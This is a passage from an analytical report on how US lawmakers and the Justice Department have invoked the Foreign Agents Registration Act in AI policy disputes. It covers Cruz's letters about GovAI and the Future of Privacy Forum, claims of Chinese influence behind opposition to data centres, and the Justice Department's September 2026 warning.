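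Democrats have sent such letters too. In 2020 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Richard Grenell, President Trump's acting intelligence chief, should have registered for past work. Robert Menendez asked the same about David Rivera, a Republican former congressman. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, joined the Republican Don Bacon in a letter about TikTok and AJ+, an online channel owned by Al Jazeera. Schumer and Menendez also targeted political opponents, but they chose individuals who had held public office, while Republicans have often targeted nonprofits.

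An accusation can be true even if the motive behind it is partisan, and there would be very little oversight if members of Congress only asked questions about their allies. A British organisation that lends staff to a British ministry, runs a conference with a British government body and advises American agencies is a fair subject for questions. Cruz could have asked GovAI directly. He and Comer had written to several of the environmental groups months before they wrote to Garland, but in the GovAI letter Cruz mentions no earlier attempt to question GovAI.

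## What followed, and how has FARA been used in AI disputes since?

Cruz gave the Justice Department until 12 December 2024 to reply. ICNL lists no reply, though it notes an agency's reply to a 2020 letter about environmental groups. This is only weak evidence that the department didn't respond, since officials can answer a senator privately. ICNL also lists no later letter from Cruz about GovAI. If the department did investigate GovAI, the public would probably not hear of it, because the department says that FARA investigations are confidential and that the unit handling them gives no updates on the submissions it receives.

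In early 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, one of the letter's main targets. Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, turned to an American group.

### The Future of Privacy Forum

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is an American nonprofit that works on data privacy and AI. Cruz wrote to its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, in 2025, after Trump had rescinded Biden's order, this time questioning the organisation directly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* accuses FPF of using federal grants to promote "left-wing AI laws" in the states.

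The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy awarded the grants in February 2024, partly to help federal agencies "support the equitable use of AI". Cruz wanted to know how FPF had spent the money and whether the grants had influenced its work in the states. The committee called FPF a "key player" in the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. The committee said the original version of the bill would have required AI systems to pass tests before anyone could use them. Cruz also objected that, after Trump told agencies to end "equity-related" funding, FPF had removed the reference to Biden's order from the title of its press release about the grants.

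Cruz held some of the same conduct against FPF as against GovAI. He listed FPF's comments to six federal bodies, including NIST, and its membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. He had treated such activities as grounds for GovAI to register under FARA. FPF is American, and the committee's release doesn't allege that it acts for anyone abroad, so Cruz relied on its federal grants instead. He seems to have objected mainly to the policies that both groups supported, and to have used whatever legal argument was available against each.

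### The 2025 change in enforcement

In February 2025 Pam Bondi, Trump's new attorney general, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct similar to traditional espionage by foreign government actors. She applied the same limit to section 951, a separate criminal law against acting for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. She told the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

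In *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025), the law firm Saul Ewing said it had expected active enforcement to continue, but that Bondi's guidance raised questions about where enforcement was heading. The guidance did not change who must register. According to the Department of Justice, the attorney general can still ask a court to order someone to register or to correct a deficient registration. The government brought a civil suit of this kind against the Irish Northern Aid Committee.

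The change made prison very unlikely for an organisation in GovAI's position, because submitting a comment to NIST does not resemble spying, but a civil suit remained possible. The administration shared Cruz's dislike of Biden's AI policy, yet it made FARA less of a threat to the group he had accused.

### Data centres and the Singham network

By 2026 members of Congress were invoking FARA in another AI dispute, over data centres, the large computing sites that run AI systems. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025 registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 71 percent opposed it and 21 percent supported it.

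On 4 June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were at least partly responsible for opposition to data centres, as Portuondo (2026) reported in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. They asked the White House and the FBI's director for a briefing. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, countered that Republicans head 55 percent of the opposition.

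Six days later, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche. Cotton (2026) conceded that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, but cited reports that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate policy and public opinion on data centres. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American-born technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States. According to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026), Cotton claimed that these groups had spent years producing content against American AI infrastructure and that the Chinese government was their "ultimate paymaster".

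Under FARA, an American who has made a home abroad can be a foreign principal, so Singham's citizenship would not rule him out. Officials would still have to show that Singham, or someone in the Chinese government, requested or directed the work.

Cotton also objected to a panel on the dangers of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted that spring. He wrote that two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates", one of them a professor at Tsinghua University. Bond's *China Spending Billions to Stop AI, Data Centers in U.S.* (2026), an article for Newsmax, instead called the two "senior Chinese officials" and said Sanders had asked them to host the event with him. If the invitation came from Sanders and not from anyone in China, the panel is poor evidence that the speakers were acting as agents.

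Cotton ended by complaining that nobody had charged any entity in the network under FARA, and asked for a "full investigation". Bondi's policy would by itself explain the lack of charges. Publishing material against data centres doesn't resemble espionage, so prosecutors had instructions not to treat it as a crime, even if the publishers should have registered.

Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans wrote to Blanche on 21 July. The letter, which Representative Gooden's office (2026) posted, asks the department to investigate foreign-linked groups that may be breaking disclosure laws and to tell Congress what it finds on four questions:

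1. whether groups campaigning on AI properly disclose funding connected to adversarial governments;
2. whether any organisations that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA;
3. whether nonprofit structures are hiding foreign influence on technology policy;
4. whether federal agencies need to coordinate more closely against covert foreign influence.

The second question is so broad that, read literally, it would cover GovAI, which has advised the US government on access to export-controlled chips, although Gooden mentions neither GovAI nor CLTR. Gooden and his colleagues were also less sure of the law than Cruz had been. They wrote of "possible vulnerabilities" in the disclosure rules, which leaves open whether some of the conduct they disliked was legal.

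The House Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax law, has pursued Singham's network through its tax-exempt status. In February 2026 it wrote to BreakThrough News and Tricontinental, asking about their income and foreign connections and whether they were acting as foreign agents. On the day of Gooden's letter it subpoenaed the head of The People's Forum, a New York activist group. The committee wanted the group's contracts and communications with foreign entities, donor details, and correspondence with Singham, as Sundaram (2026) reported in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*.

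Manolo De Los Santos, who runs The People's Forum, called the subpoena part of a "wholesale political attack on free speech". In August his group and BreakThrough News accused the committee of McCarthyism, according to *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* (Dorgan, 2026). The committee's chairman, Jason Smith, later joined Representative John Moolenaar in urging the tax authorities to investigate China-linked money behind opposition to data centres, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

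AI entered this dispute late. Before Cotton's letter, ICNL had listed seven entries in which members of Congress cited Singham, mostly over sympathy for China, the war in Gaza or protests against immigration enforcement. The People's Forum is better known for those protests than for anything it has done about data centres.

Prosecutors were also investigating Singham, though accounts differ on the alleged offences. Citing unnamed sources, Nomani (2026) reported for Fox News in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding* that a Manhattan grand jury was examining alleged financial crimes. A case based on those alone would not depend on FARA. In July, Vazquez (2026) wrote in *Communist Elite Neville Roy Singham Investigated for Foreign Agent and Tax Violations*, on the conservative website NewsBusters, that the investigation also covered "foreign agent" violations.

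### How strong is the evidence of foreign influence?

Gooden relied on a report by OpenAI and two by the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), a think tank. OpenAI published *PRC-Linked Influence Operations Are Targeting AI Debates in the US* on 10 June, the date of Cotton's letter. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it needs data centres, but that does not make its findings wrong.

BPI's first report, by Sam Lyman, a former adviser to the Treasury secretary, came out in May. Lyman described three channels of influence. Bond summarises them as Chinese state media, Singham's nonprofits, and more than $2 billion from foreign billionaires that reached groups demanding a halt to construction. Bond does not identify these billionaires as Chinese, although the headline of his article attributes "billions" to China. In a second report, in June, Lyman accused the Party for Socialism and Liberation,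 which he called the "political arm" of Singham's network, of leading a national campaign against the American AI supply chain.

Masley accepts that foreign actors have been active but doubts that they have achieved much. He thinks the evidence consists of ineffective bot farms run by tiny organisations, hostile coverage in Chinese state media, and fringe groups with money from Singham. He doubts that the Chinese government directs the bot farms. He concedes that the fringe groups have helped to block data centres in one or two places.

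Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reaches a similar view of separate research by Alethea, a company that tracks influence operations. The accounts and posts Alethea found do exist, and some apparently came from fake pages run out of Bangladesh. But in nearly all of its examples, foreign outlets were translating or reposting work by American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. When Richards asked about the effects, Alethea replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

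The boldest accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is leading investment in a huge data centre in Utah. He said he had "irrefutable" evidence that organisers of protests against the data centre were proxies for the Chinese government. He later admitted that he had "no evidence", and he now faces a defamation suit.

A particular group could still have violated FARA, since the people behind a campaign may have to register even if it fails completely.

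### The September 2026 warning

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a public warning about unregistered foreign agents. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) quotes the department as saying that FARA and section 951 help stop foreign governments from using undisclosed agents and covert funding to influence public debate illegally. In the warning's most controversial sentence, the department says that people must register or face civil and criminal penalties if they act "as an agent of any foreign power" to carry out public activities, including demonstrations "designed to further the propaganda or other goals of the foreign power".

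The department named nobody and did not mention AI or data centres, as Hampton (2026) noted in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*. It also said it protects the First Amendment rights of people who express their opinions publicly. But two days earlier Trump had written that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". On 19 September he added that his administration would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD" people.

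Klippenstein concluded from the posts and the warning that the government was threatening ordinary people who dislike AI. He may be right about the motive, but his summary of the warning omits its main condition. He told readers that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in a public activity must notify the government. The department had written that the person must be acting as an agent, which takes more than agreeing with a foreign government.

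That distinction may not reassure protesters, since few of them will know how the department decides who is an agent, and its advisory opinions have not always been consistent. On the podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026), David Aaron and Adam Hickey discussed the warning as an "unusual" announcement. Prosecuting people for demonstrating would also be hard to reconcile with Bondi's memorandum, because a protest outside a state capitol is very different from espionage.

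Wiley noted that criminal enforcement had been fairly quiet over the previous year and thought the warning might signal more of it. Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, lawyers at another firm, described the Justice Department's approach as "increasingly aggressive" in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. The department's actions since September have been mixed. In October it agreed to halt the prosecution of a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping the South Korean government in exchange for expensive gifts, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. Like Cruz's accusation, that one involved an American ally, but Cruz did not allege favours from a foreign government.

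Prosecutors then brought two new foreign-agent cases, announced on 18 November and 1 December. In the first, the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to surveil a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, which is close to the espionage Bondi had in mind. In the second, the department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) reports an additional charge of making false statements to federal agents. The department's summaries do not connect either case to campaigning about AI.

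### How the later cases differ from Cruz's letter

There is no sign that Cruz's letter led to the later ones. Gooden cites neither Cruz nor GovAI, and the long-running complaints about Singham's network are a more obvious starting point.

| | Cruz, 2024 | Cotton, June 2026 | Gooden, July 2026 | Justice Department, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country blamed | Britain and the EU | China | Mainly China, also Russia | None named |
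| Target | A research centre | Singham's network and other opponents of data centres | Foreign-linked advocacy groups | Unregistered agents, including demonstrators |
| Evidence offered | GovAI's location, officers and policy work | Funding, published content and a panel | Funding, state media and a protest campaign | None |
| Action | Asked for documents | Asked for a full investigation | Asked for an investigation and answers to four questions | Threatened civil and criminal penalties |

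Cotton asked for a Justice Department investigation, which Cruz's press release wrongly said Cruz had requested. The difference in countries matters legally as well as politically. Cruz never alleged that the British government was behind GovAI's work in Washington, whereas Cotton alleges that Chinese government money is behind Singham's groups. If investigators proved that Chinese officials also directed the groups' political work, the groups could not use the exemptions most likely to help GovAI.

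Nobody disputes that GovAI has a British parent organisation, but the groups in Singham's network are mostly American, and their critics have the difficult task of proving that someone abroad gives them instructions. The Ways and Means Committee has subpoenaed contracts and correspondence that could show whether anyone does.
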